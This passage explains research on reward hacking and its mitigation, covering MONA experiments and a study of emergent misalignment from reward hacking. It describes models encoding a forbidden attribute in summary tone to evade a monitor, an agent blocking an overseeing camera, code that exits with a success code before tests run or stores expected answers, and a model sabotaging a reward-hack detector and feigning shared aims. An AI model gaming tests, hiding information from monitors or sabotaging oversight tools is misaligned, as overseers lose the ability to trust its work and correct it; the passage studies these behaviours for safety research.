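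In another experiment, the model rewrote a loan application without the applicant's nationality, then made a decision from the rewritten version. The made-up data favoured discrimination, since the correct decision matched the applicant's nationality every time but the sign of their cash flow only 70% of the time. Under ordinary training, the model learned to hide the nationality in the tone of its summary. It described an English applicant's finances more negatively than an identical Welsh applicant's, and a monitor that looked for mentions of nationality almost never flagged the summaries. With MONA, the model scored about as well as it could without using nationality.

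The third experiment used a small grid world in which the agent had to push one box into a hole. A camera ended the episode when it detected a box going in. The agent could block the camera with one box and then push both into the hole for a double reward. Agents that planned far enough ahead learned to do this, while the fully myopic agent did not.

In *Extending MONA in Camera Dropbox*, Heath (2026) examined released data from a neural-network version of this experiment. The ordinary agent blocked the camera in 91.5% of episodes and did the task properly in 7.7%. With MONA, the figures were 0% and 99.9%. The overseer's approval in the MONA run came from a policy already known to behave well, which a designer would not have for a new task. When Heath replaced it with a learned model of approval, the best agent never blocked the camera but did the task properly in only 11.9% of episodes.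 Heath's agents trained for at most 3,072 steps, compared with about a million in the original, and mostly with a single seed. An agent that can hardly do the task has little chance to cheat, so this result doesn't show that learned approval is safe.

The approval must also not depend on what happens after the action. In the loan task, Farquhar and colleagues had a fixed copy of the model make the final decision and used the result as approval. The first model learned to pass the nationality to the copy, and the discrimination returned.

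MONA does not prevent reward hacking within a single step. In the programming task, the model could write code that recognises the expected tests and returns stored answers. MONA also reduces performance whenever the overseer cannot recognise a good strategy in advance. Farquhar and colleagues give the example of move 37 in AlphaGo's second game against Lee Sedol, which looked like a blunder to experts but turned out to be brilliant. In January 2025 they advised against using MONA for the systems of that time and recommended better monitoring instead.

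### What a model learns by exploiting its reward

Learning a reward hack on one task may affect how a model behaves on others. MacDiarmid, Wright and colleagues at Anthropic studied this in *Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Production RL* (November 2025). They told a pretrained model about ways to cheat at programming tasks, either in extra training documents or in its prompt. They then trained it on programming environments from Anthropic's real training runs that they knew were open to cheating. One trick made the test program exit with a success code before the tests ran.

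When the model learned to cheat on programming tasks, its behaviour also got worse in unrelated tests. It cooperated with malicious users, reasoned about harmful goals and pretended to share its developers' aims. When it worked as a coding agent on the research project's own software, in 12% of attempts it tried to sabotage a tool for detecting reward hacking. The programming training did not reward any of the behaviour seen in these tests.

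Ordinary safety training with chat-style prompts made the model behave well in similar chats, but it still misbehaved when it worked as an agent. More varied safety training worked better, as did preventing the cheating. A third remedy was inoculation prompting, which meant telling the model during training that cheating was acceptable in this setting. The model still cheated almost every time, but its wider misbehaviour fell by 75% to 90%. This suggests that cheating led to wider misbehaviour partly because the model had learned to treat cheating as forbidden.

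Inoculation prompting therefore reduces the side effects of a faulty reward but doesn't fix the reward, and the model can still write useless programs. The experiment also doesn't show how often ordinary training causes such behaviour, because the researchers taught the model about the tricks and chose environments where the tricks would work.
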